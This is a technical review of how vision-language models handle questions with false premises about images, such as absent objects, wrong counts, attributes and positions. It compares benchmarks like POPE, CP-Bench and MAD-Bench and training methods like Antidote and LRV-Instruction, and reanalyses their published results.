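Most false counts don't conflict with anything a model has memorised. A café table, for example, has no usual number of people sitting at it. Current models can also count small groups well. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), every model tested was close to perfect with up to four objects. GPT-5 mini remained accurate up to about seven, and the two strongest Gemini models were right about 80% of the time with 60 objects.

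Counting objects in photographs is harder. On a set of photographs with 8 to 80 objects each, models gave the exact count between 11% (Qwen3-VL-8B) and 52% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) of the time. Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, found a similar limit when open models counted simple shapes. The average error was mostly below 10% of the true count for fewer than ten shapes and grew steeply beyond 30.

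Almost any current model should be able to tell that a photograph shows two people rather than three, but few could tell that a flock has 41 birds rather than 40. A false-count score that mixes easy and hard questions therefore depends heavily on how many of each it includes.

### Why equal gains are unlikely

Suppose that a model registers a share *p* of the mismatches of some type, and that it mentions a share *m* of those it registers. If a response only counts when it names the actual error, lucky objections rarely help and the hit rate is roughly

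$$H \approx p \times m.$$

Training that teaches a general habit of speaking up raises *m* for every type of claim. It can't push *H* above *p*, so the gain depends on both the starting level and the ceiling. The values below are invented, with *m* rising to 0.9 in every row:

| False claim | *p* | *m* before | *H* before | *H* after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent object | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
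| Location | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Count that matches memory | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The hit rates for location and count start at nearly the same level, but location gains 56 points and count gains six. The habit of mentioning errors becomes equally strong for both, but someone who saw only the hit rates might conclude that the training carried over to locations and not to counts.

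Models seem to be much less accurate on counting than on existence, at least when images have been altered. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 was right on 57.7% of altered images that tested existence and 15.1% of those that tested counting. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.3% and 19.5%. A larger model doesn't necessarily do better on both. On existence, Qwen3-VL scored 31.9% with 8 billion parameters and 74.4% with 32 billion, but on counting it scored 14.8% with 8 billion and 13.0% with 32 billion.

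The ceilings can change. Vo and colleagues found that two models trained specifically to count, Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, averaged 36% on the altered pictures, about twice the average of the five main models. Training on absent objects might also raise *p* for counts if it taught a model to rely more on the image in general. But it gives the model no practice in counting, so there is less reason to expect this than a rise in *m*.

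The share of direct questions that a model answers correctly is a rough estimate of *p*. Dividing the hit rate by this share gives an estimate of *m*. Unless *p* is very small, comparing estimates of *m* across claim types is fairer than comparing the raw gains.

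## From yes/no existence questions to questions that assume an absent object

The simplest test of transfer keeps the claim type fixed and changes only the question form. "Is there a car?" and "What brand is the car?" both depend on whether the image contains a car, so a model that has learned to check claims against the image should improve on both. A model that has only become more likely to answer "no" may improve on the first question but still name a brand when asked the second about an image with no car.

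### Two tests for absent objects

The usual test of direct questions is POPE, from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023). It has six questions about each of 500 photographs, all of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three of the objects are in the photograph and three are not. In POPE's three versions, the absent objects are random, common across the whole photo collection, or often found alongside what the photograph shows (the adversarial version). An absent keyboard is a hard case if the photograph shows a laptop. Li and colleagues left false claims about number, attributes and position to later work.

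CP-Bench, which Wu and colleagues built alongside their Antidote training method, has 500 questions that assume an absent object and 500 that assume a present one. The absent objects are things people would expect in the scene, such as a railway in a picture of a train. A language model, DeepSeek-V2, drafted the questions for real photographs, and people selected the difficult ones. GPT-4o judges whether each response handles the premise correctly.

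Both benchmarks use F1 as their main score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

However, POPE counts the answer "yes, the object is there" as a positive, while CP-Bench counts a rejected premise as one. A model that goes along with every question therefore scores 66.7 on POPE and zero on CP-Bench. The original LLaVA said "yes" to at least 95% of the questions on POPE and scored between 67 and 69. So a POPE score of 86 is less impressive than it sounds, and a point on POPE is not equivalent to a point on CP-Bench.

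### Gains on POPE that mostly did not reach CP-Bench

Wu and colleagues applied three existing methods for reducing hallucination to LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested each on CP-Bench. The last two columns give the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Because the benchmark has equal numbers of true and false premises, the false-alarm rate can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Method | POPE F1 | CP-Bench F1 | False premises rejected | True premises rejected |
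|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.07 | 5.7 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| HA-DPO | 86.87 | 4.7 | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| VCD | – | 6.1 | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| SeVa | 86.66 | 24.1 | 14.3% | 4.0% |

HA-DPO uses preference training to reduce false statements about images. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, had models describe 2,000 photographs, then had GPT-4 correct the errors using detailed human annotations. They paired each corrected description, as the preferred answer, with the faulty original. GPT-4 also turned the descriptions into question-and-answer pairs, for about 16,000 pairs in total. It rewrote both sides of each pair in the same style, because otherwise the model could learn to prefer GPT-4's style instead of accuracy. Without this rewriting, the model eventually repeated the same words.

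The training raised LLaVA's POPE score by 0.8 points, but its CP-Bench score fell by one point. The model rejected 12 premises out of 500, down from 15, a difference best read as no change. On a second set of CP-Bench questions about generated images, the score rose from 12.4 to 13.1.

The POPE gain came partly from a lower threshold for saying "no". Zhao and colleagues report precision and the share of "yes" answers, from which the other rates can be calculated. Averaged over the three versions of POPE, LLaVA correctly denied about 80% of absent objects before training and 86% after, but it also wrongly denied 12% of the objects that were present, up from 9%. If a hit means denying an absent object, sensitivity (*d′*) rose only slightly, from about 2.15 to 2.22, while the criterion fell from 0.24 to 0.05. The model had mostly become more likely to say "no", which has no obvious use when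 the question is "What brand is the car?"

The contrast is sharper for MiniGPT-4, another model in the same study. Before training, it answered "yes" to almost 99% of the random POPE questions. Training raised its accuracy on them from 51% to 86%, but reduced the share of false sentences in its image descriptions only from 47.3% to 44.4%.

VCD involves no training at all. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, run the model on both the image *v* and a noisy copy *v′*, and favour words that the clear image makes more likely than the noisy one does. For a question *x* and next word *y*, the adjusted probabilities are

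$$\text{softmax}\left[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid v, x) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid v', x)\right],$$

where *α* is 1 in the main experiments and the logits are the model's raw scores for each word. The subtraction removes some of what the model would have guessed without a good view of the picture.

Wu and colleagues give no POPE result for VCD. In Leng and colleagues' tests on the same photo collection, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 from about 80 to 85 on average. The whole gain came from present objects, with the model recognising 83% of them, up from 73%. It also wrongly accepted 14% of absent objects, up from 10%. A higher POPE score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model rejects more absent objects, even when asked about them directly.

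VCD might also do little for assumed questions because of how it filters words. To avoid nonsense, it chooses only among words that are at least a tenth as probable as the most likely word. If LLaVA almost never produces an objection to a premise, the opening words of an objection will usually fall below that limit, and VCD can't make them more likely.

SeVa did help. For this method, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024, *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*) asked LLaVA the same question about an ordinary image and a distorted copy, then treated the first answer as good and the second as bad. The questions came from datasets about reading text in images and contained no deliberate false premises. After training on about 8,000 of these answer pairs, the model rejected 14.3% of false premises on CP-Bench, and *d′* rose from about 0.17 to 0.68.

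One possible explanation is that a model shown a badly distorted image partly guesses its answer from the question. Training against such guesses could teach the model to rely more on the image in general, which would also help with false premises. The effect is modest, as the model still accepts six out of seven false premises. But SeVa and HA-DPO raised POPE by similar amounts and had very different effects on CP-Bench, so the size of a POPE gain does not reliably predict how a model will handle questions that assume an absent object.

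None of these methods isolates whether training on direct questions carries over to questions that assume an absent object. Testing that would require training one copy of a model on yes/no questions alone and evaluating it on CP-Bench. HA-DPO mixes descriptions with questions, SeVa trains on a different kind of data, and VCD doesn't train the model. The comparison still shows that POPE can't substitute for a test of premise correction.

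### How Antidote makes its training data

Antidote trains on the assumed form directly. The main difficulty is finding pictures in which an expected object is missing, along with reliable information that it is missing. Wu and colleagues solve this by generating the pictures:

1. DeepSeek-V2 shortens a caption from the web and lists the objects in the scene. It also lists objects that usually appear in such scenes but that the picture should leave out, such as a bridge behind a speedboat.
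2. Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, draws the scene. The objects to leave out go into its negative prompt, a list of things to avoid.
3. An object detector, Grounding DINO, checks the result. If the generator drew a bridge anyway, the bridge comes off the list of absent objects. If it forgot the boat, the boat comes off the list of present ones. Wu and colleagues discarded about 4,000 of 14,000 scenes because one of the lists ended up empty.
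4. DeepSeek-V2 writes questions about the objects on both lists. It tended to ask for the colour or brand of every car, so the researchers showed it earlier questions about similar scenes and told it to write something different.
5. LLaVA answers each question with and without a prompt that states the relevant fact, such as the absence of the bridge. This gives the informed (good) and original (bad) answers for preference training.
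6. The researchers remove pairs in which the two answers are nearly the same, about 15% of the total, and train the model with direct preference optimization.

LLaVA itself, not a stronger model, writes the informed answers, so it could already write a suitable correction when given the relevant fact as a hint. In training, it sees the same image and question without the hint and is rewarded for the answer it gave with the hint. To do this reliably on new images, it has to find the fact in the image.

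The final mix has 20,000 examples: 5,000 questions with false premises, 5,000 with true premises, 2,000 direct questions about whether an object is present and 8,000 requests to describe an image.

The true-premise questions are meant to prevent the overcaution that came from training on false premises alone. For a false-premise question, the good answer rejects the premise and the bad answer usually accepts it. A model can satisfy all of these pairs by rejecting every premise, without using the image. That strategy fails on questions about objects that are present, where the good answer is an ordinary reply.

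The 5,000 true-premise pairs may protect less against false alarms than their number suggests, however. The bad answer in each pair is the model's own first attempt, and LLaVA-1.5-7B objects to only about 2% of true premises on CP-Bench. Most pairs therefore probably contrast a better reply with a worse one when both accept the premise, and few directly penalise a false alarm. Adding invented objections as bad answers would have penalised false alarms more directly.

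### How well the trained model tells premises apart

On CP-Bench, Antidote raised the F1 of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 5.7 to 78.4. Determining how much of that gain is sensitivity requires the false-alarm rate, but the published table contains a mistake. It lists an F1 of 78.4, an accuracy of 84.5, and a precision and recall of 73.1 each. If precision and recall were both 73.1, F1 would also be 73.1.

The F1 of 78.4 also appears in the paper's text, and the recall matches the usual pattern of the other rows. Taking those two as correct gives

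$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.784 \times 0.731}{1.462 - 0.784} \approx 0.845.$$

This is the number printed under accuracy, so the precision probably ended up in the wrong column. The false-alarm rate is then

$$F = H \times \frac{1-P}{P} = 0.731 \times \frac{0.155}{0.845} \approx 0.134,$$

where the hit rate *H* is the same as the recall. Before training, the same formula gives 0.030 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.020. Sensitivity was therefore

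$$d'_{\text{before}} = z(0.030) - z(0.020) = -1.88 + 2.05 = 0.17,$$

$$d'_{\text{after}} = z(0.731) - z(0.134) = 0.616 + 1.108 \approx 1.72.$$

With 500 questions of each kind, the standard error is about 0.17 before training and 0.09 after, so chance can't explain the increase. If the printed accuracy and recall were right and the F1 wrong, *d′* after training would be even higher, at about 2.4.

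The table compares this result with other models on CP-Bench. The other rows are internally consistent.

| Model | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0.17 | 1.97 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with Antidote | 73.1% | 13.4% | 1.72 | 0.25 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 9.6% | 2.0% | 0.75 | 1.68 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B with Antidote | 78.3% | 9.2% | 2.11 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 33.3% | 3.4% | 1.39 | 1.13 |
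| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.0% | 19.2% | 2.15 | −0.21 |

After training with Antidote, the models object much more readily and are also much better at telling false premises from true ones. The larger LLaVA reached about the same sensitivity as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model in 2024.

The comparison with Qwen2-VL-72B shows how misleading F1 can be. Without any of this training, Qwen had an F1 of 48.8, almost 30 points below the smaller Antidote model, but its *d′* was only about 0.3 lower. It could already tell many of the premises apart and mostly needed a lower threshold. LLaVA-1.5-7B seems to have needed more than a lower threshold, since its responses gave little sign that it could tell the premises apart.

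Some of the gain could still be specific to how Wu and colleagues write questions. CP-Bench uses real photographs while the training images are synthetic, but DeepSeek-V2 drafted both the training and test questions with the same prompt. The true-premise questions are also not minimal edits of the false-premise ones, so they don't fully rule out cues in the wording.

### Results on direct questions and descriptions

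Antidote also improved performance on direct questions. On POPE, F1 rose from 86.07 to 87.89 for the 7B model and from 85.67 to 88.99 for the 13B model. The gains were larger on the adversarial version, at 2.6 and 4.1 points, which makes sense because the training, like that version, used absent objects that fit the scene.

Image descriptions improved more. Wu and colleagues used CHAIR, which compares the objects mentioned in a description with those annotated in the image, and SHR, the share of sentences that GPT-4 judges to be false. The share of the 7B model's descriptions with at least one absent object fell from 19.4% to 9.4%, and the share of false sentences fell from 36.7% to 18.1%. HA-DPO had reached only 18.0% and 34.0%. Neither measure penalises omissions, so a model could improve its scores by saying less, without interpreting images any more accurately. The model's score on LLaVA-Wild,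 a set of open-ended questions, did fall slightly, and the researchers noticed that it answered difficult questions more cautiously.

The training mix contained 2,000 direct questions and four times as many descriptions, so the model practised every task on which it improved. These gains therefore aren't evidence of transfer from questions that assume an absent object to the other two tasks.

The paper's secondary experiments, which all use the same kinds of examples on LLaVA-1.5-7B, are more informative about how the skills relate. One replaces preference training with supervised fine-tuning on the good answers. The others vary the rank of the update, which limits how much training can change the model's weights. The CP-Bench scores here are for the benchmark's set of generated images.

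| Training | CP-Bench F1 | POPE F1 | False sentences | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 86.07 | 36.7% | 64.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 67.8 | 85.14 | 25.9% | 59.6 |
| Preference training, rank 32 | 12.7 | 86.68 | 28.5% | 64.1 |
| Preference training, rank 64 | 82.9 | 87.89 | 18.1% | 65.4 |
| Preference training, rank 128 | 87.8 | 85.67 | 23.9% | 47.3 |

With the smallest update, the model described images more accurately and did slightly better on POPE, but it corrected false premises no better than before. Supervised fine-tuning had the opposite effect, raising the CP-Bench score by 55 points and lowering the POPE score by almost one. The largest preference update that still produced a working model gave the best CP-Bench score, but the POPE score fell below its starting point and the score on MMBench, a test of general ability, fell by 17 points.

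Scores on direct questions and on questions that assume an object is present do not always rise together, even when the training data contains both. They should have done so more often if a single habit of checking for objects produced all these scores. The evidence is limited because the POPE differences are small and each row seems to be one training run. The paper also reports only F1 for these variants, so the very high CP-Bench score at rank 128 could partly reflect a model that rejects the assumptions in questions too readily.

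Wu and colleagues think preference training did better than supervised fine-tuning because it also teaches the model to avoid the bad answers, which fine-tuning never uses. That explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it separately from other differences between the methods, such as how large an update suits each one.

### What Antidote leaves untested

Every false premise in CP-Bench concerns something that is absent. The benchmark sorts its questions into items, scenes, activities and knowledge, but these categories describe what a question is about, not what type of false claim it contains. For example, a question about the number on a player's shirt falsely assumes that the shirt has a number, rather than stating the wrong number.

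Wu and colleagues never tested Antidote on pushback, or on false counts of objects that are present, false attributes, false spatial relations or misquoted text. Their description tests can catch a wrong colour or relation, but only in the model's own claims, so they don't measure whether it rejects a user's false claim. A model that had learned only to look for the objects named in a question could produce all of the CP-Bench results.

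### The gap in newer models

Models have improved a lot since LLaVA-1.5, but they still do worse on questions that assume an absent object is present than on questions that ask directly whether it is there. On PVFH-Bench, Wang and colleagues report averages of 77.8% for direct questions and 43.5% for questions that assume the object. Qwen3-VL-8B, for instance, scores about 89% on POPE, 81% on direct questions about absent lookalikes and 58% on questions about position that assume the lookalikes are present.

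The lookalikes account for part of the difficulty, since average accuracy was 72.8% when the same position questions assumed an unrelated absent object. Some of the errors with lookalikes may also come from reading the question charitably. Someone who asks where "the magazine" is may well mean the newspaper in the picture, but the benchmark counts giving the newspaper's position as a failure.

Scores on questions that assume an absent lookalike range from 1.9% for Gemma-3-4B to 74.8% for Qwen3.5-Plus. Qwen3.5-Plus also chose the pairs of objects, and another Qwen model judged the responses, which might have favoured it. When Wang and colleagues replaced the judge with GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.5-Plus still came first, with 72.1%. Seed-2.0-Lite dropped from 68.6% to 54.3% because it often pointed out the error but gave a position anyway, and the new judge was stricter about such responses.

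PVFH-Bench has no position questions with true premises, so its scores on questions that assume an absent object measure only how often a model catches the false premise. A model that refused every question about position would score 100%.

Reasoning before answering made things worse. The table averages the five models that Wang and colleagues tested both ways.

| Question | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
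|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about the lookalike | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Assumes an unrelated absent object | 84.7% | 74.4% |
| Assumes the lookalike | 60.9% | 40.2% |

All five models did worse with reasoning when the question assumed the lookalike. Qwen3.5-Plus fell the most, from 74.8% to 36.8%. For the two Qwen3-VL models, the reasoning version was trained separately, so reasoning itself may not explain their whole drop. But the other three models fell too, and more reasoning did not steadily improve the Seed models.

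The average on direct questions went up slightly, so the reasoning models weren't worse at recognising the objects. In the earlier estimate's terms, the share of mismatches a model registers stayed at about 0.8, but the share of registered mismatches it mentions fell from roughly 0.77 to 0.49.

The reasoning traces suggest how this happens. In one case, a user asks whether the licence plate is to the left or right of a street sign. Qwen3.5-Plus correctly concludes that there is no licence plate, but also that it still has to answer. It considers which of the other signs the user might have mistaken for one, then replies that the plate is on the right. More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' errors on assumed lookalikes involved objects that the same model had correctly identified as absent when asked directly.

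Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (Guo, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) studied two mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many small subnetworks. It paired each question with two images, one showing the object and one with the object edited out. A simple classifier then predicted whether the object was absent, using only how the model routed the words naming it before producing any answer. For a version of Qwen3-VL, the classifier gave a random absent case a higher absence score than a random present case 99.9% of the time.

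On another dataset that figure fell to 81%, so the classifier may have partly learned features of the first dataset, including traces of the editing. But its output was still useful. Whenever it indicated an absent object, Guo and colleagues ran the model again with an instruction to check whether that object was there and say so if it wasn't. On 120 pairs of images that people had checked, the share of correct answers rose from 67% to 89%, counting both present and absent objects, without any change to the model's weights. Naming the object to check helped more than a general instruction to inspect the image carefully.

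## From absent objects to false counts, attributes, spatial relations and image text

LRV-Instruction, a training set older than Antidote's, covers more than absent objects. Liu and colleagues released it in 2023 as the first large and varied training set to include deliberately misleading instructions about images. Other researchers later used several types of false claims to test models trained on it.

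### How GPT-4 wrote the false instructions

LRV-Instruction contains about 400,000 instructions with answers, spread over 16 kinds of task. GPT-4 wrote them without seeing any images. For most of them it worked from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs that typically have captions and coordinates for about 21 regions each. To get false instructions, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same captions and asked for six misleading instructions, each with a reason why it was misleading. They made three kinds:

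| Kind of false instruction | Example | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent element | Find the green umbrella on the beach | A surfer at sea, with no umbrella |
| Existing object, wrong attribute | Did you spot the surfer's pink board? | The board is white |
| Wrong knowledge | Does the chart show influenza cases in France? | It shows COVID-19 cases in Japan |

For the third kind, GPT-4 altered names, events, numbers or dates in the captions of charts and news pictures, then turned each altered caption into a yes-or-no question.

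Models learn to give GPT-4's reasons as their answers. GPT-4 had only text to work from, so some of its reasons cite that text, for instance by saying that the annotations don't mention a bird. Liu and colleagues removed answers containing phrases such as "bounding box description", but some similar wording remains. The project's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *lrv-instruction* entry, includes a question about a blue teapot on a stove, and the answer says there is "no mention" of a teapot. Such answers give a model practice in wording an objection, but a photograph contains no "mentions" to check. Ten experts reviewed 500 random examples and found 85% of the answers acceptable.

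The claims are more varied than the three labels suggest. One "nonexistent" example for the surfing photograph is a request to highlight the second surfer, which is a false count because there is only one. One "wrong attribute" example is a question about whether the board is fully under water, which concerns its position. The chart questions change numbers and dates, which is close to misquoting text in an image. Models trained on LRV-Instruction have therefore seen many false claims about existence and attributes, and at least some about counts, positions and the contents of charts, so none of these types is fully held out from training.

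The question forms are less varied. All six "nonexistent" examples for that photograph assume the missing thing is there, and most are commands to find or highlight it. Five of the six "wrong attribute" examples ask the model to confirm something ("isn't he?"). None of the twelve is a "what" or "how" question.

### How many false instructions to include

Liu and colleagues also varied the ratio of ordinary (positive) to false (negative) instructions and tested the models with yes-or-no questions. A model trained only on positive instructions got fewer than 10% of the negative questions right. A model trained only on negative instructions got over 90% of the negative questions right but only 10% of the positive ones, so it had mostly learned to say "no".

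An even mix of positives and negatives worked best, with 92% correct on positive questions and over 80% on negative ones. With two positives for every negative, the model did slightly better on positive questions (95%) but got only 50% to 60% of the negative ones right. The difference is more than a shift in threshold, because *d′* was at most 1.9 with the mostly positive mix and at least 2.2 with the even one. With two negatives for every positive, accuracy dropped to 87% on positive questions and stayed in the eighties on negative ones.

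These results all come from testing on questions from the same generator as the training data. They show that the balance matters for learning the task, but not whether the skill carries over to anything else.

### The original results by claim type

Liu and colleagues trained two open models with 7 billion parameters each. They changed only the projector in MiniGPT-4 and made a small update to the language model in mPLUG-Owl. The trained mPLUG-Owl did better.

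They first tested the models on 1,000 instructions that they had set aside and checked by hand. GPT-4 compared each response with the captions and scored its accuracy from 0 to 10. The table shows the scores for mPLUG-Owl.

| False instruction | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent element | 4.20 | 8.90 |
| Existing object, wrong attribute | 2.46 | 6.50 |
| Wrong knowledge | 2.57 | 6.25 |

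The gains are large and fairly even, at 3.7 to 4.7 points. Wrong attributes remained harder than absent objects, which Liu and colleagues explain by the finer detail a model has to see. But the training data contained all three kinds of false claim, and GPT-4 both wrote the instructions and graded the responses, so a model that had learned each kind separately would also be expected to show similar gains.

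MME, a hand-annotated benchmark, is a better test because its questions come from elsewhere. It has two questions for each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". The score for each subset is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, for a maximum of 200.

| MME subset | MiniGPT-4 before | MiniGPT-4 after | mPLUG-Owl before | mPLUG-Owl after |
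|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 68.3 | 115.0 | 120.0 | 165.0 |
| Count | 55.0 | 88.3 | 50.0 | 111.7 |
| Position | 43.3 | 68.3 | 50.0 | 86.7 |
| Colour | 75.0 | 96.7 | 55.0 | 165.0 |
| Text in the image | 57.5 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 110.0 |

Every score went up, including those for counts and text, which the training covered only in passing. However, the scale makes small changes look large. A model that says "yes" to everything scores 50, because it gets half the questions right but never both for the same image, while a model that guesses at random scores 75 on average. mPLUG-Owl started at exactly 50 on counts and positions, so the first 25 points of each gain could have come from random guessing.

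The subsets are also small, with 30 images each for counts and positions. At that size, the score from random guessing has a standard deviation of about 14 points. The trained mPLUG-Owl's 86.7 on position is within one standard deviation of the score expected from guessing. Its 111.7 on counts is well outside that range and probably reflects some real ability. Colour improved most, by 110 points, and wrong colours are among the most common examples of a wrong attribute.

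Accuracy over the whole benchmark suggests that the models did more than learn to say "no". mPLUG-Owl's accuracy rose from 55% to 78% on questions with the answer "no" and from 62% to 69% on questions with the answer "yes". With a correct "no" counted as a hit, *d′* rose from about 0.4 to 1.3 for mPLUG-Owl and from about 0.2 to 0.7 for MiniGPT-4.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. Liu and colleagues replaced part of mPLUG-Owl's usual training data with LRV-Instruction, which contains both positive and negative instructions, and they credit the variety of the positive ones for the better "yes" answers. The positive instructions could also have taught the models to count or read. Training a copy on the positive instructions alone would separate their effect from that of the negative ones, but the ratio experiment tested such a copy only on LRV-Instruction's own questions.

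On AMBER, which uses direct questions to test existence, attributes and relations, the trained model had F1 scores of 0.81, 0.70 and 0.69, compared with 0.29, 0.34 and 0.26 for the original mPLUG-Owl. LLaVA-1.5, without any of this training, was slightly better on existence (0.83) and slightly worse on attributes (0.64) and relations (0.65). Liu and colleagues attribute their model's lead on attributes and relations to the false instructions about existing objects, which is plausible, though the two models also differ in other ways.

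On POPE's questions about present and absent objects, the trained model was right 86% of the time on the random version but only 65% on the adversarial version. That 65% accuracy and the F1 of 0.73 imply that it still accepted 60% to 70% of the adversarial absent objects as present. So the training left many errors even on direct questions about whether an object was present. Oddly, the original model was more accurate on the adversarial version than on the random one, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

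### An outside test with "what" and "how" questions

The first version of MAD-Bench had 850 prompts in six categories, including one for spatial relations. GPT-4 wrote the prompts from captions of photographs, and Qian and colleagues filtered them by hand. They had found questions beginning with "is", "are" or "can" fairly easy for the best models, so they avoided these and used "what", "how" and "where" questions that state the false claim with confidence. GPT-4 then judged whether each response had accepted the false claim, and its judgements matched a human check on 97% of 500 responses.

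They tested two models trained specifically to reduce hallucination, LRV-Instruction V1 and LLaVA-RLHF. LLaVA-RLHF learned from human preferences with a reward model that also received facts about the image. The table gives the percentage of prompts that did not mislead each model.

| Claim type | Prompts | LRV-Instruction V1 | LLaVA-RLHF | LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent object | 244 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 12.4 | 81.1 |
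| Count | 188 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 71.7 |
| Attribute | 136 | 17.8 | 12.6 | 11.1 | 71.1 |
| Spatial relation | 132 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 50.4 |
| Scene | 122 | 43.8 | 38.0 | 25.6 | 94.2 |
| Optical illusion | 28 | 21.4 | 28.6 | 3.6 | 96.4 |
| Overall | 850 | 14.3 | 15.2 | 10.4 | 75.0 |

Both specially trained models did badly on MAD-Bench, consistent with the abstract's statement that such models "are not effective" on it. LRV-Instruction V1 scored 7% even on absent objects, the type of false claim its training covered most directly. Something other than an unfamiliar claim type must have caused that failure, and the same cause could explain the low scores on counts and spatial relations. The results therefore don't show that training on one type of false claim fails to help with another.

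The form of the questions is one possible explanation. Qian and colleagues suggest that LRV-Instruction's false instructions were not varied enough and were too easy, since most were of the "is/are/can" kind. The published examples partly support this, because those with wrong attributes and those about charts are mostly requests for confirmation. But the commands to find or highlight a missing object imply that it exists, so the model had some practice with false assumptions.

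The choice of model may matter as much. Ecosyste.ms lists V1 as the version built on MiniGPT-4, the weaker of the two models in Liu and colleagues' tests. If V1 is the model in their paper, its training changed only the projector and not the language model, which determines whether the answer disputes a false claim. V1 was also probably trained on only part of the data, because the project released it in July 2023 and published another 180,000 instructions and the chart questions in August.

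Most importantly, MAD-Bench has no results for the original MiniGPT-4. The training helped a little if that model would have scored 2% on absent objects, but did harm if it would have scored 10%. LLaVA-1.5 can't serve as the baseline because neither specially trained model was built from it.

The high scores on scenes may not reflect better checking either. In this category, a response fails if it repeats the false setting. MiniGPT-4 was trained mainly on long image captions, and a model that describes the picture will often give the right setting without detecting the error in the question.

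A newer test has the same gap. In *FINER*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) put one false detail among several true ones. For example, they ask whether a picture shows a cat and a pillar when it shows a cat and a door frame. The model must choose the right answer from five options for both the false question and the matching true question, so guessing succeeds 4% of the time. LRV-Instruction V2, the mPLUG-Owl version, scored 6.1% on objects, 6.8% on attributes, 5.6% on relations and 4.0% on "what" questions with a wrong attribute.

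These scores are too close to guessing to show which claim types the training helped with. Long multiple-choice questions may be too hard for a small model from 2023. Xiao and colleagues don't include the original mPLUG-Owl, and they warn that the methods they compare start from different models and data.

RLAIF-V, another method of training against hallucination, barely changed accuracy on POPE (88.0% before, 87.7% after) or on direct questions about relations (51.7% before, 52.2% after). But the score on HaloQuest, which includes questions with false premises, rose from 39.9 to 62.4. A model can therefore get much better at open-ended trick questions without improving on direct questions about relations.

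### How much the later MAD-Bench can show

Qian and colleagues later rebuilt MAD-Bench with 1,000 prompts in five categories. The new version adds text in images, drops spatial relations, and is much less balanced. They repeat in the new abstract that earlier robustly trained models are not effective, but their new results leave out LRV-Instruction and LLaVA-RLHF, so the evidence for this claim is still the 850 older prompts.

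The margins in the table are for a model that scores 25% in the category.

| Claim type | Prompts, first version | Margin | Prompts, later version | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent object | 244 | ±5 points | 778 | ±3 points |
| Count | 188 | ±6 points | 32 | ±15 points |
| Attribute | 136 | ±7 points | 24 | ±17 points |
| Spatial relation | 132 | ±7 points | 0 | – |
| Scene | 122 | ±8 points | 115 | ±8 points |
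| Image text | 0 | – | 51 | ±12 points |

For attributes, a score of 25% means that the model rejected 6 of 24 false claims. The usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{24}} \approx 0.17,$$

or about 17 points either way. A single question moves the score by four points. With so few prompts, even a training method that raised the true rate from 25% to 40% would usually go undetected. To detect such a gain four times out of five takes about 150 questions of each type, if a separate set of questions is used before and after. The first version came close to that for four claim types, but the later one reaches it only for absent objects.

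The overall score is more precise, but a model that rejected every absent object and accepted every other false claim would score 77.8%. That would put it third among the 19 models in the later results, behind GPT-4V and GPT-4o.

Scores for the same model also differ a lot between versions of the benchmark. mPLUG-Owl2 resisted 8% of the false counts in the first version and 34% in the second, while its score on absent objects fell from 22% to 15%. GPT-4 wrote the first version's prompts from captions, and GPT-4o wrote the second version's from the images. A category score therefore depends heavily on how the questions are written, and a comparison of counts with absent objects is reliable only to the extent that the two sets of questions are similarly difficult.

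Neither version has questions with true premises, so a gain on MAD-Bench could be nothing more than a lower threshold.

### The same instruction helps some claim types and not others

Qian and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no training. They put a paragraph before each question with instructions to analyse the image step by step and check the question against it. The later version lists what to compare: visible objects, quantities, descriptive terms such as colours and sizes, and the setting. It includes an instruction to check any number of items in the question against what can be counted in the image.

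The table shows the change in percentage points for the five models in the later version.

| Model | Absent object | Count | Attribute | Scene | Image text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-Llama3-v2.5 | +68 | −15 | +50 | +67 | +47 |
| Phi-3-vision | +25 | −6 | +17 | +22 | +20 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | +22 | −24 | +8 | +19 | +2 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | +16 | +4 | +19 | +15 | −8 |
| GPT-4V | +11 | −10 | +4 | +10 | +2 |

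MiniCPM-Llama3-v2.5, a small open model, went from resisting 18% of false claims about absent objects to resisting 86%. Its overall score rose from 19% to 82%, even though its score on false counts fell from 31% to 17%. One would expect this pattern if telling a model to check mostly made it more likely to question whether things exist.

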